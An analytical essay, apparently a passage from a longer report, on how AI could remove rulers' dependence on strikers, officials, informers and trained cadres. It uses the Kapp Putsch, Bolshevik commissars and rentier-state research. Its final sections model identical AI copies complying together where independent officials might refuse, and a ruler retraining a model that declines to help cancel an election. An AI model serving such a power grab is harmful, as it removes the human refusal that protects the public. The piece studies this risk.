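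In real work, AI agents still fall well short of handling a week's work on their own. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the company's figures. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers said that most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had come from people. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was up to 40 per cent of their team's members or 30 per cent of its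 compute.

A ruler who wants to replace a striking control-room crew has little use for AI that succeeds only 50 per cent of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates how long a task can be before the success rate of agents in the AI companies' own research falls below 80 per cent. He puts the limit at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Reliability is also a problem in ordinary office work. OpenAI reports that on a test using real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra gave the right answer on all five attempts for 62.5 per cent of the questions, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

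If AI could do the research needed to improve itself without people, it might quickly acquire the abilities it still lacks. People at Anthropic remain in control of the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR found some signs that AI working fully autonomously would soon contribute more.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of interviews and access to internal data, also estimated how much this assistance speeds the company up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration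 to AI. In informal polls, staff had put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main estimate. That estimate also falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

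AI research still needs people. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. OpenAI's research staff also thought that people were still better at choosing which directions to pursue and at judging code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. One of them doubted that this advantage would last long.

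A formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the most research that people could achieve with unlimited compute while some research tasks still needed them:

maximum research = L / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the number of researchers and a is the share of tasks that AI can do. The remaining term, σ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the researchers can achieve at most 100 times what they could without AI. At 99 per cent, the limit is 10,000 times. But in both cases research stops if the researchers walk out, because L is then zero.

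The share of an activity that AI has automated is therefore a poor guide to people's leverage. Under these assumptions, people who do the last 1 per cent of an essential activity can stop all of it, and they lose that power only when AI can do all of it. As of November 2026, the evidence shows AI doing a fast-growing share of research and programming, but not all of either. It does not show that people have become dispensable in those fields, and it is even weaker evidence about jobs in which answers cannot be checked automatically.

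### The people AI depends on

Even a system that could do every office job would need chips, electricity and maintenance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several kinds of compute among the possible bottlenecks in AI progress, alongside human labour and data. The people who supply compute may therefore be able to obstruct a government that relies on AI, much as the oil workers obstructed the Shah.

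Chip makers are the hardest to replace. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and a rival would need many years to match either company. But a strike at a chip factory would stop only the supply of new chips, while those already in data centres would keep working for years. The leverage also belongs mainly to workers and governments in Taiwan and the Netherlands, so a ruler elsewhere could depend heavily on them and still not need his own citizens.

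Electricity is different because a data centre stops as soon as its power supply does. This gives power workers leverage, which they had long before AI and would keep until machines could run and repair the grid. Governments can weaken that leverage by installing backup generators and spreading data centres across regions. Staff at a single data centre have less leverage because the owner can run another copy of the AI system elsewhere.

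The people who build data centres are scarce too. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that construction workers on these projects earn about $81,800 a year in the United States, 32 per cent more than on other projects, and that some electricians earn $260,000. The country will need roughly 300,000 more electricians over the next decade, as well as replacements for 200,000 who are due to retire. The high pay of data-centre construction workers resembles the temporary premium that Restrepo predicts for people whose tasks AI cannot yet do. A walkout would delay new data centres but would not shut down existing ones.

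Laboratory staff can likewise stop improvements to an AI system more easily than they can stop the use of a finished one. If every researcher at OpenAI resigned, a government that already had a copy of its best model could keep using it. But the government would need those researchers if the model failed in a new way or a rival state's AI pulled ahead, and it would struggle to replace them because people still supply most of the key ideas. The researchers' answers to OpenAI's survey suggest that this could change quickly, since many would already rather lose 40% of their colleagues than their AI agents.

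A dispute in early 2026 tested what one company's refusal could achieve. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar protections.

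The six months are a rough value for T when one supplier refuses and others are willing to replace it. Anthropic could make the department change suppliers but could not deny the government advanced AI. If OpenAI's protections hold, Anthropic's refusal may still have influenced the terms of the government's access. A joint refusal by all the leading companies would be far more powerful, but each would gain by supplying the government while the others refused. A government could also use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. No developer could then withdraw it.

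How long such leverage lasts depends on who holds it. A single company may keep it for months, because it has competitors, while chip makers could keep it for many years. The AI companies' own plans suggest that laboratory staff will lose it soon. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. That is 16 months after the survey in which its staff valued their agents so highly, and the company may miss the date. If it succeeds, and the system can supply the key ideas as well as the engineering, a walkout by OpenAI's researchers would no longer stop the research.

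## Officials, tax collectors and informers as a limit on rulers

A government with all the oil, chips and electricity it wants still needs someone to carry out its decisions. Officials, tax collectors and informers have always done this work, and any of them can do it slowly or badly, or stop.

### Between an order and its execution

Suppose a ruler orders a tax of one tenth of every grain harvest. He doesn't know how large the harvests are, so he relies on local assessors. An assessor can record 60 sacks where there were 100 and split the tax saved with the farmer. A collector can mislay the file, or decide that widows are exempt. The ruler sees only a disappointing total, which could be the result of fraud or bad weather. He can send inspectors to find out, but he then needs someone to check their work too.

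These losses multiply as an order moves down. If it passes through five levels of officials, and each carries out nine tenths of what it receives, about 59 per cent (0.9⁵) of the order reaches the farmer, compared with 90 per cent if there were only one level. Software that assessed and collected the tax on instructions from the ruler's own office would therefore be very useful to him, even if its assessments were no better than his officials'. But he would lose officials who might save him from his own mistake by quietly ignoring a ruinous order.

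Delay and distortion happen every day. Open refusal is rarer, since an official who refuses alone usually just loses his job. In Germany in March 1920, many officials refused together, and the government they refused to serve lasted less than a week.

### The Kapp Putsch, 13–17 March 1920

The Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to shrink its armed forces, and early in 1920 the elected government ordered the Freikorps, right-wing volunteer units, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, decided to overthrow the government instead. His partner was Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist who ran East Prussia's agricultural credit banks. Their main force was the Ehrhardt Brigade, a Freikorps unit of about 5,000 men.

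On the night of Friday 12 March the brigade marched on Berlin. The army's leaders declined to fight it, and President Friedrich Ebert and most of his ministers left the city before dawn. As he left, the government's press chief gave an official named Arnold Brecht a call for a general strike to pass to the newspapers. In his memoir, excerpted as *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966), Brecht recalls that he had half an hour left. He collected the Chancellery's metal stamps and put them in his overcoat, because he remembered how feeble the 1918 revolutionaries' decrees had looked without an official stamp.

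On Saturday morning the brigade occupied the ministries, newspaper offices and main crossroads of the government quarter, and Kapp proclaimed himself chancellor. A man with two soldiers carrying hand grenades asked Brecht to work for him. Brecht replied that he had sworn an oath to the constitution and knew only one chancellor, Gustav Bauer. The man pointed out that Brecht had also sworn an oath to the Kaiser and had then worked for Ebert. Brecht answered that in 1918 the lawful chancellor had told officials to work for Ebert, but no lawful authority had told them to work for Kapp. He walked out with the stamps. The people he met on the street were hurrying to work as usual and had not yet heard about the new government.

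The main trade union federation and the federation of salaried employees backed the strike that afternoon. According to *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider, 2021), the strike was largely confined to Berlin on Sunday, when the Communists dropped their initial opposition to it. On Monday it spread to the whole country, and 12 million people stopped work. Trains and trams stood still, nobody delivered the post or connected telephone calls, and factories and government offices closed. Berlin had no gas, water or electricity.

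Kapp, meanwhile, needed three days to find somebody to type the manifesto announcing his seizure of power, as the historian David Clay Large recounts in *Kapp Putsch*. The central bank, the Reichsbank, refused to release money for his troops' wages. Kapp told Hermann Ehrhardt, the brigade's commander, to take the money from the treasury by force, but Ehrhardt refused, saying he was an officer, not a bank robber.

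Kapp also offered the unions places in his government, and when their leader Carl Legien turned him down, he threatened strike leaders and pickets with summary execution. Soldiers fired on strikers in several towns, but the strikers stayed out. Kapp gave up and fled on 17 March, and Lüttwitz soon followed. The brigade left the next day, and when onlookers booed, its soldiers fired machine guns into the crowd and killed 12 people.

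#### How much each refusal contributed

People who have written about the putsch disagree about who defeated it, and some of them had a stake in the answer. Brecht attributes the collapse "in equal measure" to the plot's shallowness, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most senior ministry officials, of whom he was one. Schneider, a historian of the labour movement writing for a foundation close to the Social Democrats, credits the unions with rescuing the republic. Large calls it a myth that the workers rescued it alone, and thinks conservative bureaucrats and an army leadership that wouldn't help the plotters mattered just as much.

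The officials refused first, on Saturday morning, before anyone had stopped work. Their refusal left Kapp unable to issue orders that anyone would recognise, but a country can get through a weekend without a government, and given a few weeks he could have appointed replacements. The strike left him too little time to do that. By Monday the capital he nominally governed had no water or light, and he resigned two days later. From this order of events, it seems likely that the officials prevented him from governing and that the strike determined how soon he had to admit it.

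The two groups also overlapped, because railwaymen, postal workers and telephone operators worked for the state, and many officials joined the strike before their own federation endorsed it. Schneider dates that endorsement to 16 March, while Conrad (2020), in *Vor 100 Jahren probten Rechtsextremisten den Staatsstreich in Berlin*, says the officials' associations joined on the 14th. On either date, the strike and the civil service's refusal were not sharply separate.

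The money is the clearest case of a small group withholding something vital. A handful of bankers could keep 5,000 armed men from being paid. But the bankers could not have resisted a raid, and their refusal held only because Ehrhardt refused to carry one out. The stamps were only a nuisance, since a determined government can have new ones made.

The officials were also less loyal than Brecht's account suggests. Many in the eastern provinces sided with Kapp, and Prussia afterwards removed three provincial governors, three district governors and 88 county administrators for their readiness to follow him. The historian Sebastian Haffner, in *Die deutsche Revolution 1918/19*, judged that most senior officials sympathised with the plot and were waiting to see who would win. Their waiting hindered Kapp in much the same way as loyalty to the government would have, because he needed people to type,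 pay and sign, and they did none of these things while they waited.

Brecht himself identified the main limit of this protection. In 1920 officials could obey the lawful president by disobeying Kapp, but in 1932 and 1933 the lawful president appointed Franz von Papen and then Adolf Hitler as chancellor, and most officials carried on working. Hitler's government dismissed Brecht within days. Officials are therefore a much better defence against someone who seizes power by force than against someone who is lawfully appointed.

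### What subjects hide from a ruler

Kapp had no time to build a secret police. Rulers who do have time face a different problem, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). A dictator can frighten people into obedience, but the more they fear him, the more they hide what they think of him, and the less he knows about how much support he has.

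Suppose 30 of every 100 subjects oppose the ruler, and fear makes nine in ten of them claim to support him. Only three admit their opposition, so he believes 97 per cent support him. If the number of opponents doubles to 60 and fear stays the same, six admit it, and the support he sees falls to 94 per cent. A majority now opposes him, but the drop in reported support is small enough to be chance. If he responds with more repression, reported support may even rise, because more opponents would hide their views.

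A dictator's own staff have the same reason to hide bad news from him, which makes the problem worse. Wintrobe argued that dictators therefore supplement fear by buying loyalty, overpaying the people whose support they need most. Rulers have also traditionally used informers, who hear what people say when they think no official is listening.

#### Human informants in China

China has more surveillance cameras than any other country, but Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that they have not reduced its need for informers. Using figures that local governments had published in yearbooks and similar records, he estimated that about 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or roughly 10 to 15 million people, serve as informants of some kind.

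According to Pei, the Communist Party's reach into workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods makes this possible. Local police and party committees recruit the informants and keep lists of people to watch, as they did long before facial recognition existed. The cameras extend a system that already involved a great many people.

He extrapolated his totals from the places that happened to publish numbers, and local officials may exaggerate how many informants they run. Many of those informants probably report little of value. Still, even a third of his estimate would be a very large number of people. It also makes sense for a state to use informants alongside cameras, because a camera can record that six people entered a flat, but one of the six can report what they discussed.

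#### What facial recognition added

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that the technology has an effect of its own. It compares reports of local unrest in China with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. The data cover 9,267 incidents from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

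The economists found that unrest in a place led its authorities to buy more facial recognition. It is harder to establish whether the purchases then reduced unrest, because authorities buy most where they expect trouble, which could make the technology look useless or even harmful. To get around this problem, the economists used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest for reasons unrelated to the police. Weather that normally favours protest led to less of it where the authorities had bought more facial recognition.

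Beraja, Kao and colleagues report in the 2021 version of *AI-tocracy* that firms with these contracts went on to innovate more for commercial customers as well as for the government. They suggest that a regime's spending on control and its progress in AI can therefore sustain each other.

The incidents come from a database of news reports, so the study would overstate the effect if places that buy more cameras also censor the news better. Its data also end before today's language models appeared. And although it shows fewer protests, it doesn't show that the authorities knew better what people wanted. In November 2022, after years of such purchases, protests against China's Covid-19 restrictions broke out in several large cities within days of each other. The police later traced many participants, but they had not prevented the protests, and the government dropped most of the restrictions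 the following month.

Pei therefore disagrees with Beraja and colleagues less than it first appears. Facial recognition makes protest more dangerous, so rulers depend less on people choosing not to cause disruption. It does much less to replace informants, who tell rulers what people think and plan.

#### AI trained on censored text

A ruler could in principle use a language model to read everything a population writes and learn what people think. But the model would be trained on text that frightened people wrote and censors edited. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts tested a small version of this problem in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). They trained the same kind of language software on Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia subject to government censorship, and on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The software trained on Baidu Baike associated democracy with more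 negative words, and this slant carried over when the researchers used it to help sort news headlines into positive and negative.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that a government that measured opinion with such an AI system would partly be reading its own propaganda. They argue that AI could make autocrats more confident in their mistakes because its answers look objective.

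A government can reduce the problem by training its models on uncensored foreign text, which most developers use anyway, and keeping the censored material for the public version. It can also watch what people do instead of what they write, for example by tracking how much cash they withdraw or whether they have stopped attending party meetings. Behaviour is harder to fake, but it is ambiguous, because someone who stays away from a protest out of contentment looks the same as someone who stays away out of fear. People may also confide in a chatbot what they would never tell a neighbour, though probably only until they learn who reads the conversations. These methods don't remove the dilemma, because it arises from fear, and any ruler who punishes what he discovers creates more fear. But they could allow him to live with it using far fewer than 10 million informants.

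### Revenue that does not come from people

Collecting tax from millions of households takes staff, records and substantial voluntary compliance. A government that can live on other income can do without all three. Political scientists call a state financed mainly by income such as oil rents a rentier state, an idea Hossein Mahdavy developed in 1970 from the example of Iran. The theory holds that a ruler who doesn't tax his people has no need to bargain with them over spending, and little reason to make them more productive. But the Iranian oil workers' strike of 1978 showed that even oil income depends on the cooperation of the people who produce it.

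Drago and Laine built their "intelligence curse" on this theory, with AI in place of oil. They propose detecting it by watching where the government's money comes from. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and they would take similar shares from AI companies elsewhere as a sign that the curse is taking hold. They think it would last longer than the oil version, because oil states have some incentive to prepare for their wells running dry, whereas AI does not run out.

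Oil states differ widely, though. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a head from natural resources in 1995–2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people still lived in abject poverty. Since neither ruler needed his people's taxes, revenue cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog attribute it to threats of revolt, which persuaded rulers such as Oman's to spend oil money on welfare.

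#### The dispute over oil and democracy

The general claim that oil supports autocracy rests on statistics that political scientists have argued about for a quarter of a century. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences.

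Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons can mislead. Countries with oil may be autocratic for older reasons, and weak governments with few other sources of income may drill most eagerly. They assembled much longer data series, some beginning in the nineteenth century, and compared each country with its own past. On average, countries did not become less democratic as their oil income grew.

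Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long series mixes two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then governments nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross looked separately at the years after this change, they found that oil did help autocrats survive.

If they are right, oil in the ground matters less than who receives the income. Likewise, AI would make a government a rentier only if it could tax or own the AI companies. If the companies kept the profits or earned them in another country, the government would just lose the wages it used to tax. A government that lived on taxes from five companies could manage with very few tax collectors, but it would depend heavily on those companies, which would give their owners, and no one else, leverage over it.

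#### Replies to the critics

Drago and Laine answer several objections to their argument. One is that customers will always want people in some jobs, such as teaching. They reply that parents may well want human teachers, but governments will no longer have a reason to fund the schools. Another is that AI will make everyone so rich that neglect won't hurt. They accept that abundance would soften the effects, but they see no point at which greed or rivalry between states stops, and they doubt that any comfortable arrangement is stable for people without power. A third is that culture and institutions resist economic incentives. They reply that incentives tend to outweigh both in the long run, as when farming societies almost everywhere became hierarchical.

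They also reject fear of revolt as a remedy, despite the example of Oman. They expect surveillance and drones to defeat uprisings, and they point out that a ruler who buys off his people under threat can return to repression once the threat has passed.

The reply about schools proves too much. Rich democracies spend vast sums on pensioners, most of whom will never work again and whose health care brings the treasury no return, largely because pensioners vote. Drago and Laine allow for votes as a second reason to care about people, and they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The standard example is Norway, which had a stable democracy and an honest civil service for decades before it found oil.

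So the loss of tax revenue would remove one of two supports. The vote might preserve the other for a long time, but it binds a ruler only if officials count it honestly and soldiers and civil servants obey the winner. Soldiers and civil servants had to decide whether to obey in 1920.

### What governments have handed to AI

Governments describe both AI systems that help officials and those that replace them as automation, so the two are easy to confuse. One test is whether the work would stop if the officials who work with the system stayed home for a week. If it would, the system is a tool and the officials keep their leverage. Otherwise, the system has replaced them, even if they keep their job titles.

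In tax auditing, AI has mostly assisted auditors rather than replaced them. The US Internal Revenue Service announced in September 2023 that it had used AI to help choose 75 of the country's largest partnerships for audit. Choosing them takes little time compared with the audits, which still need specialists who can read a partnership's accounts and argue with its lawyers. The agency's staff fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The cuts came mainly from resignation offers that the Trump administration made across the government, so they are weak evidence of how many auditors AI can replace.

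Benefit offices have gone further, sometimes with much cruder software. From 2016 Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid benefits by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months without work appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while claiming. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies before demanding money, but under Robodebt the letters went out without that check, and recipients had to prove them wrong. By the time the government abandoned the method, under legal challenge, it had raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

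By the week-at-home test, Robodebt had replaced its officials, although it used no AI and did their job badly. A government can do without competent staff if it is willing to let other people suffer for its mistakes. The courts, which the government still obeyed, eventually stopped the scheme.

Amsterdam took more care with Slimme Check, a model meant to identify benefit applications that deserved investigation. The city tested the model on real applications in 2023 and dropped it when it proved biased and no better than the caseworkers.

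Censors have long had to automate some of their work because there is too much material for people to read. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples designed for a language model that would flag politically sensitive posts. Older filters look for forbidden words, which writers avoid with puns and allusions, and a language model can catch many of these. Chinese platforms still employ many human censors, who handle doubtful cases and newly forbidden topics. Their share of the work is probably shrinking, and their job seems the most exposed to current AI of all those described here.

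The change is less obvious in policing. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces the development and use of six government AI systems, including Slimme Check, number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. The police systems mostly produce a match or a warning, and an officer then has to stop or arrest someone, so the warnings would have little effect if officers didn't act on them.

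Yet Sania and colleagues also found that the people meant to check the systems' output often failed to do so properly, which made human oversight worthless in practice. They found these weaknesses in both democracies and autocracies, along with a tendency to reuse administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment. They chose systems with enough public documentation to study, so their six cases cannot show how common these problems are. An officer who approves every match can still refuse to make an arrest, but he has already stopped using the judgement that once let officials soften an order, so this discretion can disappear years before the job does.

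These examples suggest which parts of an administration a usurper could soon get from software, though none comes close to an administration that runs without people. Kapp spent three days looking for a typist and never got his soldiers paid. With today's systems he could have drafted the manifesto in a minute, and anyone with the right credentials could have paid the brigade through payroll software. He would still have needed crews for the trains and the waterworks. Someone in Brecht's position, with half an hour before the troops arrived, could also have revoked the credentials instead of taking the stamps.

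## Copyable AI workers and the shortage of loyal, trained staff

Kapp found 5,000 soldiers more easily than he found a typist. With more time he could have hired typists and accountants, but he would still have needed skilled people who would not betray him. A group of such people is called a cadre, and rulers have rarely had a large enough one.

A tax inspector or a staff officer needs years of training and practice. Loyalty is harder to judge than skill, because everyone who wants a post claims to be loyal. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a new ruler's finance ministry. Only 100 have the skills, and 20 of those secretly oppose him. His investigators catch 16 of the 20 opponents but also mistakenly reject 20 of the 80 loyal candidates. He gets 64 officials, four of whom are waiting for a chance to harm him. Stricter vetting would catch some of the four but leave more posts empty.

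Loyalty can also change after vetting. An official who was sincere when the ruler hired him may change sides once the ruler looks likely to fall, and the most capable officials are the best judges of when that is.

### Why a ruler might prefer a mediocre minister

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this problem in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a dictator chooses a chief minister, or vizier. Enemies may then plot against the dictator, and the vizier decides whether to side with them. A competent vizier is better at telling strong plots from weak ones.

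An example with invented payoffs shows why this matters. If the vizier joins, strong plots succeed 80 per cent of the time and weak ones 20 per cent, and half of all plots are strong. He gains 10 if a plot he joins succeeds, loses 15 if it fails, and gets 0 if he stays loyal. A mediocre vizier cannot tell strong plots from weak ones, so he gives every plot a 50 per cent chance. Joining is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5, so he stays loyal. A competent vizier can recognise a strong plot, and joining one is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5. He therefore joins every strong plot, and 80 per cent of them bring down the dictator.

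The dictator could threaten a harsher punishment, but he can carry it out only if he survives. A strong plot fails just 20 per cent of the time, so the penalty would have to exceed 40 to deter the competent vizier, compared with 10 for the mediocre one.

Egorov and Sonin's main result is that dictators accept less competent ministers to get loyal ones, and that weak and vulnerable dictators have the most reason to do so. This loyalty-competence trade-off limits what a dictator can do, because mediocre ministers govern badly.

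In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) derives the trade-off from what subordinates could do elsewhere. In his model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and that choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. A competent subordinate can expect a good position under someone else, so he has less to lose if the dictator falls.

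Neither model measures how much competence real dictators give up. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists behind the vizier paper called it a "toy model", useful for seeing roughly how something works but not for precise forecasts. Rulers can also avoid mediocrity by hiring able people they distrust and paying others to watch them.

### Tsarist officers under Bolshevik commissars

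The Bolsheviks took this alternative in 1918. The old Russian army had disintegrated, and only 20,000 of the 300,000 volunteers the government had hoped for joined the new one, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. After German troops defeated this force in February, Leon Trotsky, the new commissar for war, recruited the tsar's former officers to build a regular army. Some came from landowning families whose estates the peasants had just seized.

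Many Bolsheviks objected because they thought a small but "pure" army of industrial workers would be more reliable and effective than a mass of conscripts under officers of the old regime (Figes, 1990, *Red Army Mass Mobilization*). Trotsky defended his policy before the Fifth Congress of Soviets in July 1918, and the congress adopted it (Trotsky, 1918, *Soviet Resolution on Military Matters*).

He had little choice, because the Red Army had trained too few commanders of its own. Cliff writes in *Trotsky*, drawing on Soviet statistics, that it took in 48,409 former officers during the civil war. Its own courses produced 39,914 commanders, but two thirds of them graduated in 1920, so only about 13,000 were available during the worst fighting in 1918 and 1919. The former officers were even more dominant at the top, making up 85 per cent of front commanders and 70 per cent of divisional commanders,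 according to a Russian historian's calculations relayed on a hobbyist's page, Pygmy Wars' *Commanders in the Red Army*.

To control his officers, Trotsky attached a political commissar to each one from company commander upwards. The commissar saw the same reports as the officer, and no order was valid without his signature. By signing, he vouched that the order had a military purpose and was not an attempt to help the enemy, but not that it was a good order. Trotsky also had his staff keep a register of officers' families, so that a man who changed sides would leave his wife and children behind as hostages. This was meant to make the penalty severe enough to deter a competent man.

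#### What the double staffing cost

Each army command needed one person to command and another to watch the commander, so a thousand commands needed 2,000 people. *Trotsky on Labor, Discipline, Order* describes the army's leading bodies as made up of one military specialist and two commissars, so these needed three people for each specialist's post.

The commissars had to be reliable, and the government was short of reliable people. If all 48,409 officers had held such commands at the same time, giving each a commissar would have taken more than a quarter of the 180,000 Communists in the army in October 1919. The true share was lower, because many officers did other work and not all of them served at once. But the army badly needed those Communists elsewhere. A military historian whom Cliff cites estimated that the army regarded units with less than 4 or 5 per cent party members as ineffective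 and those with 12 to 15 per cent as shock troops.

Somebody also had to supervise the commissars. A bureau was founded for this purpose in April 1918, and within about a year a larger Political Administration replaced it (Livitskiy 2011, *Setting up the system of bodies of political work in Red Army*).

The commissar system also weakened command. Some commissars took over military decisions, and Trotsky warned them that confusing their role with the commander's "kills the sense of responsibility". A commissar without military training would also have had trouble telling a treacherous order from a bad one. Trotsky (1919), in *The Military Writings of Leon Trotsky*, called the commissars a temporary institution that would end once enough commanders were both skilled and politically reliable. That took much longer than he expected. The editors' introduction to *Trotsky on the Role of Military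 Commissars* (1918) dates the final settlement to the Second World War, when commissars became subordinate to commanders.

The Bolsheviks won the civil war with this army, but commanders of regiments, divisions and even whole armies still defected to the opposing Whites, sometimes taking their troops with them. Cliff writes that they defected more often when the Red Army's position looked worse, as Egorov and Sonin's competent vizier does. Cliff admired Trotsky and defends even the hostage-taking as necessary, so his judgement of the policy deserves some caution. The shortage of trained officers is hard to dispute, since a government with enough of its own would hardly have put the tsar's former officers in command of most of its divisions.

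### The cost of copies

A government would pay once to train an AI system for an officer's or an official's work, and after that only to run each copy. People and copies cost the same when

n × h = F + n × r, which gives n = F / (h − r)

Here n is the number of posts, h is the cost of training, vetting and paying one person for ten years, F is the cost of training and testing the AI system, and r is the cost of running enough AI to fill one post for ten years.

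As an invented example, suppose F is $1 billion, h is $500,000 and r is $100,000. People and copies then cost the same, $1.25 billion, at 2,500 posts. For 100,000 posts, people would cost $50 billion and copies $11 billion. If the government could adapt an existing system for $10 million, it would break even at 25 posts. If r were higher than h, copies would never be cheaper. Copies don't need sleep, which lowers r. Forethought estimates that a copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so one copy could fill roughly five posts.

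How quickly a ruler can fill posts may matter more than how much it costs. The Bolsheviks' courses took two years to train about 13,000 commanders. A ruler with a suitable AI system could fill 13,000 posts as soon as he had enough computers to run the copies.

The ruler would save much less if he distrusted the copies and gave each one a human commissar. If a commissar cost $300,000 over the ten years, the saving on each post would fall from $400,000 to $100,000 and the break-even point would rise to 10,000 posts. With commissars at $400,000 or more, copies would never pay for themselves. But if one person could watch 100 copies, supervision would cost only $3,000 a post and the break-even point would barely change. The saving therefore depends on how closely people must watch the copies, and so on how far the ruler can rely on them.

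Copying could also end the trade-off between loyalty and competence. A competent vizier betrays the dictator because he wants what the plotters offer. An AI system with no use for those rewards would stay loyal however accurately it estimated the plot's chances of success. A ruler could then fill every post with the most capable system he had, which no dictator has been able to do with people.

### Twenty decisions or one

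Suppose a ruler needs 20 officials to go along with cancelling an election, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If 20 identical copies of an AI system hold the posts instead, and they all make the same decision, the chance that all 20 comply rises to 90 per cent, even though each copy is as likely to refuse as each official was.

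This comparison assumes that all the officials are equally likely to refuse, that none of them knows what the others will do, that the ruler cannot replace anyone in time, and that the copies always act alike. It also assumes that he needs all 20 officials, and the result changes a lot if he needs fewer.

| How many of the 20 must comply | Independent people | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 12% | 90% |
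| At least 18 | 68% | 90% |
| At least 16 | 96% | 90% |

A ruler can usually manage routine work such as collecting taxes with 16 officials out of 20, and in that case independent people serve him slightly better than copies. But in a secret plot, one person who refuses can also warn a court or a newspaper, so copying would help a ruler most with the orders he has the strongest reason to hide.

Real officials do not decide independently, either. In March 1920 many German officials waited to see who would win, and armed units often shift allegiance together in a similar way. Copies may also diverge, because they see different information and because language models generate their words partly at random. If the copies made a single shared decision half of the time and decided independently the other half, all 20 would comply about 51 per cent of the time, still four times the figure for people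 deciding independently.

The ruler might also be able to lower the 10 per cent before he gave the order. He could ask a copy of the AI in a simulation whether it would help him cancel an election, have his engineers retrain the system if it refused, and delete the record. He couldn't ask 20 officials the same question without warning them that he was thinking of it.

#### Copies that fail together

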